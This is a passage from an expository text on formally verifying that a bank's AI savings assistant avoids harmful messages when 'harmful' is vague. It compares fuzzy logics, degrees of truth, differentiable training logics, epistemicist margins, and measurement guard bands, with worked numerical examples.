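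The thorough semantics preserves the laws of logic but not the penumbral connections between different messages. Twenty borderline messages have 2²⁰ completions, or just over a million, but at most 21 of these correspond to a threshold.

An engineer can restore the connections by stating them explicitly. Yorsh and colleagues study programs that rearrange linked lists. They write an "integrity formula" that only genuine memory layouts satisfy, and use a theorem prover to check whether the property follows from this formula and the known labels. If it doesn't, they check whether the property's negation follows, so each query takes at most two calls. In one test, the theorem prover showed that the first element of a list with at least two elements was linked to another, which the ordinary three-valued method could not determine. But such a prover may run forever on some questions. It also failed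 to show that every list has a last element, because its reasoning also covered infinite lists.

The integrity formula for the bank's messages is much simpler. The engineer sorts the messages by degree of harm and adds one implication for each neighbouring pair, such as "if B is harmful, so is C". If two messages have the same degree, she adds the implication in both directions. She also requires each message to keep its label throughout a trajectory. This leaves only the labellings that some threshold can produce. Because there are finitely many messages, a program can always work out what follows from the formula.

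None of this is necessary for a plain prohibition. The worst-case completion for "always not harmful" labels both B and C as harmful, and a threshold of 0.40 gives the same labels, so all three methods agree. Menghi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the three-valued and thorough semantics agree on most LTL formulas of practical use. But that finding does not cover penumbral connections, and both semantics return "unknown" for the bank's rule about editing. The bank could therefore use an existing three-valued tool for "always not harmful", but for any rule that compares one message with another, it should include the thresholds in the model or add the implications.

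## Calculating with degrees of truth in fuzzy logic

Checking every threshold gives messages B and C the same result, "neither true nor false", although C is harmful at four of the five thresholds and B at only two. Fuzzy logic can represent this difference because it lets a sentence be true to any degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The degree of a complex sentence depends on the degrees of its parts. The verifier calculates a degree for the whole specification, and someone has to decide how high it must be.

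### From degrees of harm to degrees of truth

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to describe classes without sharp boundaries. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, but a fuzzy set contains it to some degree, which a membership function specifies. Joseph Goguen's *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969) developed this idea into a logic for vague words and applied it to the sorites argument.

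For the savings assistant, suppose "harmful" has the following membership function, where d(x) is the degree of harm of message x:

μ(x) = 0 if d(x) ≤ 0.40

μ(x) = (d(x) − 0.40) / 0.20 if 0.40 < d(x) < 0.60

μ(x) = 1 if d(x) ≥ 0.60

The function rises in a straight line across the range of admissible thresholds. "A is harmful" is true to degree 0, "B is harmful" to degree 0.25, "C is harmful" to degree 0.75, and "D is harmful" to degree 1.

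These numbers are degrees of truth, not degrees of harm. Message A does some harm (0.20), but "A is harmful" is completely false. A lie worse than D would do more harm than D, but calling it harmful would be no truer than calling D harmful.

Degrees of truth also differ from probabilities. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012) illustrates the difference with power outages. "Tomorrow there will be a power outage" may have a probability of 3.8%, but by the end of tomorrow it will be either true or false. "Tomorrow the number of power outages will be low" may be true to degree 0.038, and counting the outages will not change that degree to 0 or 1. Similarly, the bank can know everything about message B and still give "B is harmful" a degree of 0.25.

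### Three rules for "and"

Fuzzy logicians calculate the degree of "P and Q" with a t-norm, a function ⊗ that takes two degrees and returns one. The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and α ⊗ 1 = α for every degree α. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions. The table gives the three best known, with their rules for "or", "if" and "not".

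| | Gödel (minimum) | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | min(α, β) | αβ | max(α + β − 1, 0) |
| α or β | max(α, β) | α + β − αβ | min(α + β, 1) |
| if α then β, where α ≤ β | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if α then β, where α > β | β | β/α | 1 − α + β |
| not α | 1 if α = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if α = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − α |

In each column, the degree of "if α then β" is the highest γ for which α ⊗ γ is at most β. "Not α" means "if α, then something completely false".

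As a result, "B is not harmful" gets 0 in the first two columns because "B is harmful" has a degree above 0. Negating twice raises "B is harmful" from 0.25 to 1. Zadeh instead combined the minimum with the negation 1 − α. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − α with all three t-norms, as do the calculations below. "Not harmful" is then true of B to degree 0.75 and of C to degree 0.25.

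| Sentence | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is harmful and C is not | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| C is harmful and C is harmful | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.50 |
| B is harmful or B is not harmful | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 1 |
| None of forty messages is harmful, if "not harmful" is true of each to degree 0.98 | 0.98 | about 0.446 | 0.20 |

The forty messages in the last row each have a degree of harm of 0.404, barely inside the borderline region. The minimum returns the value of the worst message, however many there are. The product multiplies forty values of 0.98 together, and Łukasiewicz's rule adds up their forty shortfalls of 0.02 from 1. As Frigeri and colleagues note, no t-norm gives a higher result than the minimum.

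Łukasiewicz's rule for "if" also suggests an attractive diagnosis of the sorites argument. Between 0.40 and 0.60, each extra 0.01 of harm lowers the truth of "not harmful" by 0.05. So "if this message is not harmful, neither is one that is 0.01 worse" is always true to degree 0.95 or more, which would explain why people accept it. But each use of it can lower the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.05, so twenty uses can take it from 1 to 0. This diagnosis depends on the choice of rule, because under the other two rules for "if", the last of the twenty steps is completely false, since it goes from a statement true to degree 0.05 to one true to degree 0.

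### Why rewriting a specification can change the result

In classical logic, "P and P" is equivalent to P, "P or not P" is always true, and "P and not P" is always false. Under the minimum, only the first law holds. For example, "B is harmful and B is not harmful" gets 0.25 instead of 0. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, only the second and third hold, and under the product, none do. The distributive law, which says that "P and either Q or R" is equivalent to "P and Q, or P and R", also fails under the product and Łukasiewicz's rules.

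No t-norm can keep all of these laws. Suppose that α ⊗ α = α for every α. If α ≤ β, then

α = α ⊗ α ≤ α ⊗ β ≤ α ⊗ 1 = α

so α ⊗ β is always the smaller of the two, which means that ⊗ is the minimum. "P and not P" then gets the smaller of α and 1 − α, which is above 0 in every borderline case.

An engineer who replaces a specification with a classically equivalent one may therefore change its degree of truth. For example, the bank's rule that editing must never turn a harmless message into a harmful one can be written in two classically equivalent ways. When the editing program replaces C with B, "If the edited message is harmful, so is the draft" gets 1 in all three logics, because B's degree of harmfulness, 0.25, is below C's, 0.75. "It is not the case that the edited message is harmful and the draft is not" gets 0.75 with the minimum, 0.9375 with the product and 1 with Łukasiewicz's rules.

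Repetition has a similar effect. If the bank's rulebook forbids harmful messages on its first page and again in the chapter on savings accounts, an assistant that sends B once gets 0.5625 under the product instead of 0.75. Splitting a claim into cases, a common move in verification, can lower its degree even under the minimum. "A is not harmful" gets 1, but the classically equivalent "Either B is harmful and A is not, or neither is harmful" gets 0.75.

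Repetition has a partial remedy. In any logic built on a continuous t-norm, α ⊗ (if α then β) equals the minimum of α and β, so the engineer can use the minimum as a second "and" wherever a condition might appear twice. She then has to decide which of the two she means by each "and" in the specification.

Andreoni and colleagues worked out which formulas can be rewritten without changing their value in temporal logic on finite trajectories. "Always not harmful" and "not eventually harmful" have the same value under all three t-norms, so the basic property can be written either way. "P holds until Q does, or forever" can be evaluated step by step as a single operator, or as "P until Q" joined by "or" to "always P". The two versions have the same value under the minimum t-norm but can differ under the other two. In a two-step trajectory where P has degrees 0.5 and 0.4 and Q has degrees 0.6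 and 0.7, the product t-norm gives 0.764 for the single operator and 0.792 for the longer version. Łukasiewicz's rules give 1 and 0.8, so a verifier that requires at least 0.9 would accept the single operator and reject the longer version.

### "Always" in fuzzy temporal logic

Fuzzy temporal logics usually calculate "always P" by combining the degrees of P at every step with the t-norm. Frigeri and colleagues object that, with the minimum, the step with the lowest degree alone determines the value for the whole trajectory. They add operators for "almost always" and "soon", and their example is an electricity grid that should keep appliances available "almost always". Tolerating a few exceptions makes sense for a power supply, but a rule against harm should normally be strict enough that one message D among a thousand harmless ones fails the assistant.

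Automatic verification is possible in Gödel temporal logic, even though the logic has infinitely many degrees of truth. Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues (2022) proved in *Time and Gödel* that deciding whether a formula is completely true on every possible trajectory is PSPACE-complete, as it is in classical linear temporal logic. The complexity could not be lower, because the fuzzy logic contains the classical one. Some combinations of fuzzy logic with related modal logics are undecidable.

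Proving it was difficult because some formulas have only infinite counterexamples. One such formula, put in terms of harm, is "at some point, if this message is harmful, so is the next". With Gödel's "if", this is less than completely true only if the truth of "harmful" drops at every step forever, which requires an infinite trajectory and infinitely many degrees. A program that searches through finite models can't find such a case. Aguilera and colleagues instead search through finite structures in which a moment may have several possible successors, and show how to unwind these into genuine infinite counterexamples.

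An ordinary search is enough to check the savings assistant's basic property, without any of these methods. If "always" is computed with the minimum, the value of "always not harmful" is 1 minus the highest μ(x) among the messages that the assistant can send, and the search will find the message with the highest μ(x).

### What an acceptance cut-off certifies

A regulator who learns that an assistant scores 0.75 still needs an acceptance cut-off c, the lowest score that passes, to decide whether to allow it. Andreoni and colleagues use 0.5 when they classify trajectories.

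With the minimum, "always not harmful" reaches c exactly when μ(x) ≤ 1 − c for every message x that the assistant can send. Putting in the membership function, for any c above 0, gives

d(x) ≤ 0.60 − 0.20c

| Cut-off c | Highest degree of harm that passes | Messages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | A, B |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | A, B |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | A, B, C |

So the membership function and the cut-off together set a sharp limit on the degree of harm. The bank turned to fuzzy logic because it had no good reason to prefer one threshold, but it now needs a reason to prefer one cut-off. Verification is sound relative to that limit. But a cut-off of 0.75 allows message B, which competent speakers who use the two lowest thresholds call harmful. Only a cut-off of 1 avoids this, and it certifies the same assistants as checking every threshold, except for any that send a message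 at exactly 0.40.

The choice of t-norm makes no difference to "always not harmful" at a cut-off of 1, because all three give 1 only if every step gets 1. At lower cut-offs, the product and Łukasiewicz's rules are stricter than the minimum and depend on the length of the trajectory. With Łukasiewicz's rules, the value is 1 minus the sum of μ(x) over all steps, or 0 if that is negative. At a cut-off of 0.90, the assistant can therefore send five messages like the forty above, but not six.

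This budget limits the sum of degrees of truth, not the total harm. The assistant could send message A a thousand times, doing 0.20 of harm each time, without using any of the budget.

A cut-off below 1 also makes long proofs risky. Suppose a verifier accepts every premise that is true to degree 0.9 and then reasons classically. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, a chain of ten conditionals that are each true to degree 0.9 can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. The verifier has to either track the loss of truth at each step or start only from completely true premises.

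### Using degrees of truth to train neural networks

AI researchers mostly use fuzzy logic for a different purpose, training neural networks to meet a requirement. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. If a requirement is either true or false, a small step usually doesn't change whether the network meets it, so there is no way to tell whether the step helped. A differentiable logic translates the requirement into a number that changes gradually with the network's output.

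The minimum is poor at this, because only the worst-satisfied part of the requirement affects the result. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) wanted an "and" whose value rises whenever either part improves, which they called shadow-lifting. They proved that no such "and" can also be associative (so that grouping makes no difference) and idempotent (so that "P and P" equals P). If shadow-lifting means that the value strictly increases with each part, the proof is short. Associativity and idempotence give

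a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b

Since changing the second part always changes the result, a ∧ b must equal b. The same argument applied to the first part shows that a ∧ b also equals a, which is impossible when a and b differ. So an associative "and" that suits training will change its value when a condition is repeated.

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Rocq to compare four fuzzy logics and two logics from machine learning. None has every property they wanted. Of the three t-norms above, only the minimum is idempotent and only the product is shadow-lifting. While formalising the logics, they also found errors in earlier proofs on paper, including their own. One error was in translating comparisons such as "x is at most y" into numbers between 0 and 1, a step that had seemed too obvious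 to check.

Experiments by Andreoni and colleagues show how much the choice matters in training. They trained a network to recognise images, such as handwritten digits, by giving it sequences of them and telling it only whether each sequence obeyed a temporal rule. When the rule involved two classes of image, the network recognised 99.9% of images correctly with either the product or the minimum, and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz's rules. With eight classes, it recognised 89.2% with the product, 37.6% with Łukasiewicz's rules and 19.9% with the minimum.

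Their explanation is that the minimum passes a training signal to only one step of a sequence. With Łukasiewicz's rules, "always" over n steps gives no signal unless the average degree of truth exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.975 for forty steps. So the t-norm that preserves all the temporal equivalences they studied was the worst for training on complex rules. A bank that trains with the product should therefore not assume it can also rewrite its specification freely.

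Working directly with degrees was also faster than the usual alternative, which first converts the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. The automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. On sequences of 200 steps with eight classes, the logical part of training took 1.57 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 23.84 and 32.58 seconds for two methods based on automata.

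Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* that fast training and a high score do not prove that a network meets a requirement. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and required that small changes to an image never change the answer. They then tested each network with an attack, which searched for a change that broke the requirement, and a formal verifier, which tried to prove for a sample of images that no such change exists.

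| Logic used in training | Images that withstood the attack | Images formally verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The verifier had 30 seconds per image and left fewer than 1% of images undecided for the three fuzzy logics, so it disproved the requirement for almost every image it examined. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the fuzzy training signal vanishes once a requirement appears satisfied, so training misses nearby violations. The attack may have missed so many violations because it is a search whose success depends on the loss it follows. The 46.0% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and the networks were small.

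Quantitative Linear Logic uses the whole number line, with lower numbers counting as truer and anything up to 0 as satisfied. Its rule for "and" is

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

which approaches the larger, and so the less true, of a and b as p grows. Stating a condition twice adds only (log 2)/p. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a requirement holds exactly when its value is at most 0 in the limit of infinite p. Training uses a finite p, where this can fail. For example, if p is 5 and two conditions each miss by 0.05, "one or the other holds" gets about −0.09, which looks like success. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound connecting the training value to the real requirement, which is why they still need the verifier.

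All these experiments use requirements with sharp boundaries. The network either gives the right digit the highest score or doesn't, and the numbers measure how far it is from doing so, or how confident it is. The results are good evidence about training, but they don't show that "harmful" has degrees of truth.

### Where the numbers come from

Critics of fuzzy logic ask what could make "B is harmful" true to degree 0.25 rather than 0.26. The membership function was a straight line only because that was the simplest choice. The bank could instead have used the share of the five admissible thresholds at which B is harmful (0.40), or the share of the 100 customers who call it harmful (0.30). "B is not harmful" would then be true to degree 0.60 or 0.70 instead of 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.65, B would fail only if the bank used the share of thresholds.

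Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, still argues that truth must come in degrees. He relies on a definition of vagueness that Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, quotes from an earlier paper. A predicate F is vague if, whenever a and b are very similar in the respects relevant to F, "a is F" and "b is F" are very similar in respect of truth. Williams (2011), in a review of the book titled *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains that borderline cases, blurred boundaries and sorites arguments are all supposed to follow from this principle. A sharp threshold violates it, because "this message is harmful" can be completely true of one message and completely false of another a hundredth apart from it. With the membership function above, the degrees of truth for two such messages differ by at most 0.05.

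Weatherson remarks that Smith never defines the relevant respects precisely, though the idea is clear enough. For "harmful", the obvious candidate is the degree of harm, so someone must decide how to weigh financial loss against distress before applying the principle.

Smith's own theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, addresses the worry about false precision. On this theory, the way people use a word leaves many membership functions acceptable and none uniquely correct. A verifier can apply the theory by checking them all. If the acceptable functions give "B is harmful" degrees from 0.20 to 0.45, then "B is not harmful" is true to at least degree 0.55, which the verifier can report. For "always not harmful", it only has to check the function that gives the highest values, just as it only had to check the lowest threshold before. Reporting a lower bound is more honest than reporting a single exact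 degree, but the bank still needs a cut-off. The principle about similar cases may be a good reason to prefer Smith's theory as an account of vagueness, but it doesn't help the bank choose that cut-off.

One can also use only the order of the degrees. Aguilera and colleagues show that Gödel temporal logic has the same valid formulas if one replaces the numbers with positions in a linear order, so nothing in the logic depends on the size of the difference between 0.25 and 0.26. The drawback is that Gödel's "not" makes "not harmful" completely false of every borderline message. The same assistants then pass "always not harmful" as pass a cut-off of 1, so the intermediate degrees don't affect which assistants pass.

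### Degrees that follow the rules of probability

Fine's argument about the pink and red blob is a more serious objection, because it applies to degrees too. "B is harmful and C is not" should have degree 0, and "B is harmful and B is harmful" should have degree 0.25. But both combine 0.25 with 0.25, so any t-norm must give them the same value. The minimum gives both 0.25, which is wrong for the first, and Łukasiewicz's rule gives both 0, which is wrong for the second.

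Smith denies that examples of this kind put fuzzy theories in conflict with ordinary usage. The experiments on "tall and not tall" give him some support, since many people accepted such sentences about borderline cases. Fuzzy logic can also express the link between B and C as a conditional, "if B is harmful, so is C", which gets the value 1. But a verifier has to evaluate the formula the engineer wrote. If two versions of the editing rule get different values, the bank has a problem whether or not fuzzy theories fit ordinary usage.

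The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids the objection by denying that the degree of "P and Q" depends only on the degrees of P and Q. Her degrees, which she calls verities, are described by Decock and Douven (2017) as degrees of closeness to clear truth that have the formal structure of probabilities. The verity of "P and Q" is the verity of P multiplied by the verity Q would have if one decided to count P as true. Anyone who decides to count B as harmful has to count C as harmful too, so "C is not harmful" would have a verity of 0 under that decision. "B is harmful and C is not" therefore has a verity of 0. "C is harmful and C is harmful" has a verity of 0.75, the same as "C is harmful".

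Because verities follow the rules of probability, classically equivalent sentences always have the same verity, so rewriting a specification as an equivalent one cannot change the result. Classical reasoning is also safe within known limits, since the verity of a valid argument's conclusion falls short of 1 by no more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls.

Edgington does not say where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven propose that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a space of possible cases. The savings bank can get them more simply, by spreading the thresholds evenly from 0.40 to 0.60 and taking a sentence's verity to be the share of thresholds at which the sentence is true. This gives B 0.25 and C 0.75, the same values as the membership function.

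The bank can then calculate the verity of an entire specification with the ordinary proofs from the previous section. The four messages allow three classifications within this range:

| Thresholds | Share | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.25 | B, C, D |
| above 0.45, up to 0.55 | 0.50 | C, D |
| above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 0.25 | D |

For an assistant that sends A and B, "always not harmful" holds in the last two rows, so its verity is 0.75. If the assistant also sends C, the verity is 0.25. The even spread is an assumption, and someone who considers low thresholds more plausible would get lower figures.

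Philosophers disagree about what such a number means. Edgington holds that verities are not new truth-values, and suggests that her theory and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* rejects that suggestion because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities relate to truth-values. It also objects that her arguments about truth-values presuppose a particular conception of truth. The bank doesn't have to take a side to report the share of thresholds at which its proof succeeds.

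The t-norms remain useful as estimates when nobody has worked out how the sentences are connected. If P and Q have verities α and β, then

max(α + β − 1, 0) ≤ verity of "P and Q" ≤ min(α, β)

Łukasiewicz's rule gives the lower limit on the verity of "P and Q", and the minimum gives the upper limit. The product is correct if P and Q are independent. For the forty messages that are each "not harmful" to degree 0.98, the verity of "none of them is harmful" is 0.98 if they share one scale and one threshold. If we don't know how the messages are connected, it could be as low as 0.20. A verifier that uses Łukasiewicz's rule will never overstate the verity of a conjunction, but one that uses the minimum or the product may.

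## Keeping a margin from a sharp but unknown threshold

Epistemicists hold that "harmful" has one sharp threshold, which nobody can locate. Classical logic therefore applies to "harmful" as it does to any other predicate, without truth-value gaps or degrees of truth. But because the threshold is unknown, the verifier can certify only messages that stay a safe distance below it.

### Arguments for a sharp threshold

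The best-known epistemicists are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. One of Williamson's arguments tries to show that truth-value gaps are incoherent. Applied to message B, it runs:

1. "B is harmful" is true if and only if B is harmful.
2. "B is harmful" is false if and only if B is not harmful.
3. Suppose the sentence is neither true nor false. Then B is not harmful (by line 1), and it is not the case that B is not harmful (by line 2), which is a contradiction.

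Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, replies that someone who believes in truth-value gaps can accept line 1 only in the weak sense that whenever one side is true, so is the other. If "B is harmful" has no truth value, then the claim that it is true is false, so the two sides differ in status. It therefore doesn't follow that one can negate both sides, as line 3 does.

Sorensen imagines two clones who grow at the same rate, one starting slightly before the other. The one who starts first should become tall first, so at some moment he is tall and the other is not. Since the head start can be as small as we like, Sorensen concludes that "tall" must have a sharp threshold. Wright objects that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. Unlike "has grown taller", "is tall" isn't precise, so a tiny head start need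 not produce a moment when one clone is definitely tall and the other definitely not.

Both replies seem to work, so neither argument shows that there must be a sharp threshold. Williamson also has a more general reason for accepting one. He thinks classical logic is so much simpler, more powerful and better tested than its rivals that it would be sensible to keep it and accept the hidden thresholds that come with it.

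### Why nobody could know where it is

An epistemicist also has to explain why we can't find the threshold. Suppose it is really 0.50. Message B, at 0.45, is then not harmful, and the bank's compliance officer believes that it is not. Williamson's explanation of why she doesn't know this has six steps:

1. The threshold of "harmful" depends on how people use the word.
2. People could easily have used it slightly differently, and the threshold would then have been slightly different, say 0.44.
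3. Nobody would have noticed, and the officer would still have judged "B is not harmful", in the same words and for the same reasons.
4. Her judgment would have been false, because 0.45 is above 0.44.
5. A judgment counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have gone wrong by judging in the same way.
6. So the officer does not know that B is not harmful, although it is true.

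She can know that A is not harmful, since no slight change in usage would move the threshold down to 0.20. More facts about message B wouldn't help her, because the obstacle lies in the language. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*, calls the second step "semantic plasticity", a term from John Hawthorne.

The argument has to be about the word's meaning because a simpler version fails. On the usual form of the margin-for-error principle, which Dorr (2005) gives in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, anything a person knows is also true in all sufficiently similar situations. This explains why someone who glances at a stadium doesn't know that it holds exactly 20,000 people. It can't explain why nobody knows whether 100 grains make a heap, because if they do, they do so in every situation. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson therefore distinguishes worldly differences, such as Jack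 having less hair, from semantic ones, such as "bald" having a slightly more demanding meaning. Only semantic differences produce the ignorance that is special to borderline cases.

The same principle may explain why the sorites argument is tempting. If someone knows that a message is not harmful, then a message 0.01 worse is not harmful either, provided that the margin is at least 0.01. This closely resembles the argument's false premise, but it can't be applied a hundred times in a row. Applying it again would require someone to know that the next message is not harmful, and the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone knows this.

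### Objections and replies

Nothing in how people use the word "harmful" seems exact enough to set the threshold at 0.50 rather than 0.51. Williamson answers that the threshold depends on many speakers in a way as hard to trace as the causes of next month's weather. He adds that a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. Dorr asks whether usage might sometimes support two candidate thresholds equally, with no default to choose between them. The default would also be a poor guide for a verifier, because it counts borderline messages as neither "harmful" nor "harmless".

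MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, raises what seems the most serious objection. Speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they mean. But someone looking at a row of apples can ask for "the large apple" or "a few of the large apples", and she rarely has an exact cut-off in mind. Her hearers can't work out which cut-off she intends, and a cut-off that nobody could know plays no role in communication. People do share constraints, such as the smallest apple that anyone has called large so far. MacFarlane concludes that beyond these constraints there is no fact about the threshold to be uncertain about. He admits that epistemicism's rivals have hidden boundaries too, for example between "harmful" being true to degree 1 and being true to a slightly lower degree.

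Even if there is a sharp threshold, Williamson may not have explained why we can't find it. Wright, who doesn't believe in such thresholds, points out that the explanation should also cover why we can't rule out places where the threshold might be. If the threshold is 0.50, it does not lie between 0.45 and 0.46, but we can't know that either. Williamson's appeal to shifts in meaning seems to answer this, since the threshold could easily have been there. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, challenge the safety principle itself. If what the officer actually believes could not have been false, why should it matter to her knowledge that her words could have meant something else? Williamson has a partial reply from mathematics. A mathematical truth could not have been false either, so a safety test that ignored meaning would count a lucky guess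 at a theorem as safe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sorensen instead holds that a borderline statement is true or false but nothing in the world makes it so, so there is nothing for inquiry to find. Dorr, in *Vagueness without Ignorance*, denies that ignorance is the problem. Hesitating to call a two-thirds-full glass "pretty full" feels quite unlike hesitating over whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) says that much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from assuming that we can know every truth. That may be correct, but it doesn't show that there is a truth about where the threshold lies.

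The bank can keep a margin without settling this dispute. It only needs everything below 0.40 to be clearly not harmful, and all these philosophers could accept that.

### One margin for the word and one for the instrument

So far each message has had a known degree of harm. In practice the bank would estimate it with a harm scorer, perhaps a language model trained on people's comparisons. Suppose the scorer's reading r is never more than 0.05 from the true degree d, and the threshold t lies somewhere from 0.40 to 0.60. The bank wants to be sure that d < t. The worst case combines the highest degree compatible with the reading and the lowest threshold:

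r + 0.05 < 0.40

so it certifies only readings below 0.35. Messages with a true degree below 0.30 always pass, and messages between 0.30 and 0.40 may pass or fail, depending on the scorer's error. If the real threshold is 0.60, the bank also rejects every harmless message from 0.40 upwards.

The two margins have different causes. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) separates them in a formal model, using the example of a robot tasting coffee. The amount of sugar belongs to the objective state of the world, while the sensor reading and the cut-off for "sweet" belong to the robot's subjective state. The robot reports "sweet" if the coffee is sweet in every plausible situation that fits its subjective state. The coffee is "definitely" sweet if it counts as sweet in every situation with the same amount of sugar, whatever the reading or cut-off. The bank's limit of 0.35 allows for both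 kinds of variation. A better scorer would shrink the margin of 0.05 but never raise the limit above 0.40.

The scorer's margin also needs to be kept up to date. *Margins and Errors* notes that a weighing scale's margin of error changes over time and with its environment. A harm scorer that is accurate to within 0.05 on this year's messages may be less accurate on a new kind of message, especially if the bank trains its assistant to get low scores.

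### Guard bands in measurement

Testing laboratories have long used margins of the second kind. The international guide JCGM 106, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), covers cases such as a rule that waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. The limit on the true value is called the tolerance limit, the limit on the measured value is the acceptance limit, and the interval between them is the guard band. For the bank's scorer, the guard band runs from 0.35 to 0.40.

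A wider guard band lowers the consumer's risk (accepting an item that breaks the requirement) and raises the producer's risk (rejecting an item that meets it). OIML treats the limits on both risks as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences of error.

The guide assumes that someone has stated the tolerance limit and that the measured property has an essentially unique true value. The mercury rule meets both conditions. Nobody has stated the limit for "harmful", so the bank uses the lowest candidate. A message has a unique degree of harm only once the bank has fixed the weights for financial loss, distress and loss of considered choice.

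"Accurate to within 0.05" can also mean either that 0.05 is two standard deviations, as quoted uncertainties generally are in the guide, or that 0.05 is the largest possible error. A proof needs the second meaning. Under the first, if the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025, and nothing else is known about the message, a reading of 0.35 leaves a 2.3% chance that the true degree is above 0.40.

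### Measuring the margin of a whole trajectory

Engineers who verify controllers use a similar idea for properties that extend over time. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, makes statements about quantities that change, such as a car's speed. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), gave each formula a robustness degree ρ, which measures how far a trajectory is from changing the verdict. If rₖ is the scorer's reading at step k, the main rules are:

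ρ(r < θ, k) = θ − rₖ

ρ(¬φ, k) = −ρ(φ, k)

ρ(φ ∧ ψ, k) = min(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))

ρ(φ ∨ ψ, k) = max(ρ(φ, k), ρ(ψ, k))

ρ(G φ, k) = the minimum of ρ(φ, j) over all steps j from k onwards

The formula is true if ρ is positive and false if ρ is negative. If every reading changes by less than the size of ρ, the formula's truth value stays the same.

Suppose three messages in a row have readings of 0.20, 0.32 and 0.15. For "always below 0.40", the steps have margins of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.25, and the trajectory's margin is the smallest of these, 0.08. This exceeds the scorer's largest error, so the verifier can certify the trajectory. If the second reading were 0.37, the margin would be 0.03, and the true degree at that step might not be below 0.40 even though the reading is.

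The same rules handle more complex properties, such as requiring that a message at 0.30 or above be followed immediately by one below 0.25. A step satisfies this if its own reading is below 0.30 or the next is below 0.25, so its margin is the larger of 0.30 − rₖ and 0.25 − rₖ₊₁. The first step's margin is max(0.10, −0.07) = 0.10, and the second's is max(−0.02, 0.10) = 0.10. The last step has no successor, so its margin is 0.30 − rₖ = 0.15. The trajectory's margin is the smallest of these, 0.10, so the scorer's error can't change this result either.

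These rules resemble fuzzy logic with the minimum, but the numbers are distances on the scale of harm, not degrees of truth. Their sign always agrees with classical logic, so "P or not P" never gets a negative value. The size of the margin, however, can depend on how the engineer writes the formula. With exact readings, "A is below 0.40" gets 0.20, while the equivalent formula "either A is below 0.40 and B is below 0.50, or A is below 0.40 and B is not below 0.50" gets only 0.05. An awkward formula may therefore prevent a safe system from being certified, but it can't cause an unsafe one to be certified.

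### A probability for the threshold

The lowest threshold may be very unlikely to be the real one. Laboratories sometimes use a more lenient rule in such situations. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, includes examples in which an item passes if the probability of false acceptance is at most a set maximum. To apply this to "harmful", the bank would treat the threshold as a random variable T. If T is uniform between 0.40 and 0.60, then for a message in that range

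P(x is harmful) = P(T ≤ d(x)) = (d(x) − 0.40) / 0.20

If the maximum risk is 5%, the true degree can be at most 0.41, and subtracting the scorer's margin lowers the limit on its reading to 0.36. The formula is the same as the membership function in fuzzy logic, but 0.25 is now the probability that B is harmful, not the degree to which "B is harmful" is true.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. The table also includes the thresholds of the 100 customers from the section on annotators and a triangular distribution that rises from 0.40 to a peak at 0.50 and falls to 0.60.

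| Distribution of the threshold | Probability that B is harmful | Highest true degree at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.40 to 0.60 | 25% | 0.41 |
| Triangular with its peak at 0.50 | 12.5% | about 0.43 |
| Five thresholds, equally likely | 40% | just below 0.40 |
| Thresholds of the 100 customers | 30% | just below 0.40 |

In the last two rows, 5% of risk buys nothing, because the threshold of 0.40 alone has a probability of 20% or 10%.

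### Where the probabilities could come from

Epistemicists can argue that everyone must have such probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in terms of bets. Someone who bets against every possible threshold for "old" is certain to lose one of the bets if old age begins at one of them. So she should give each candidate at least a small probability.

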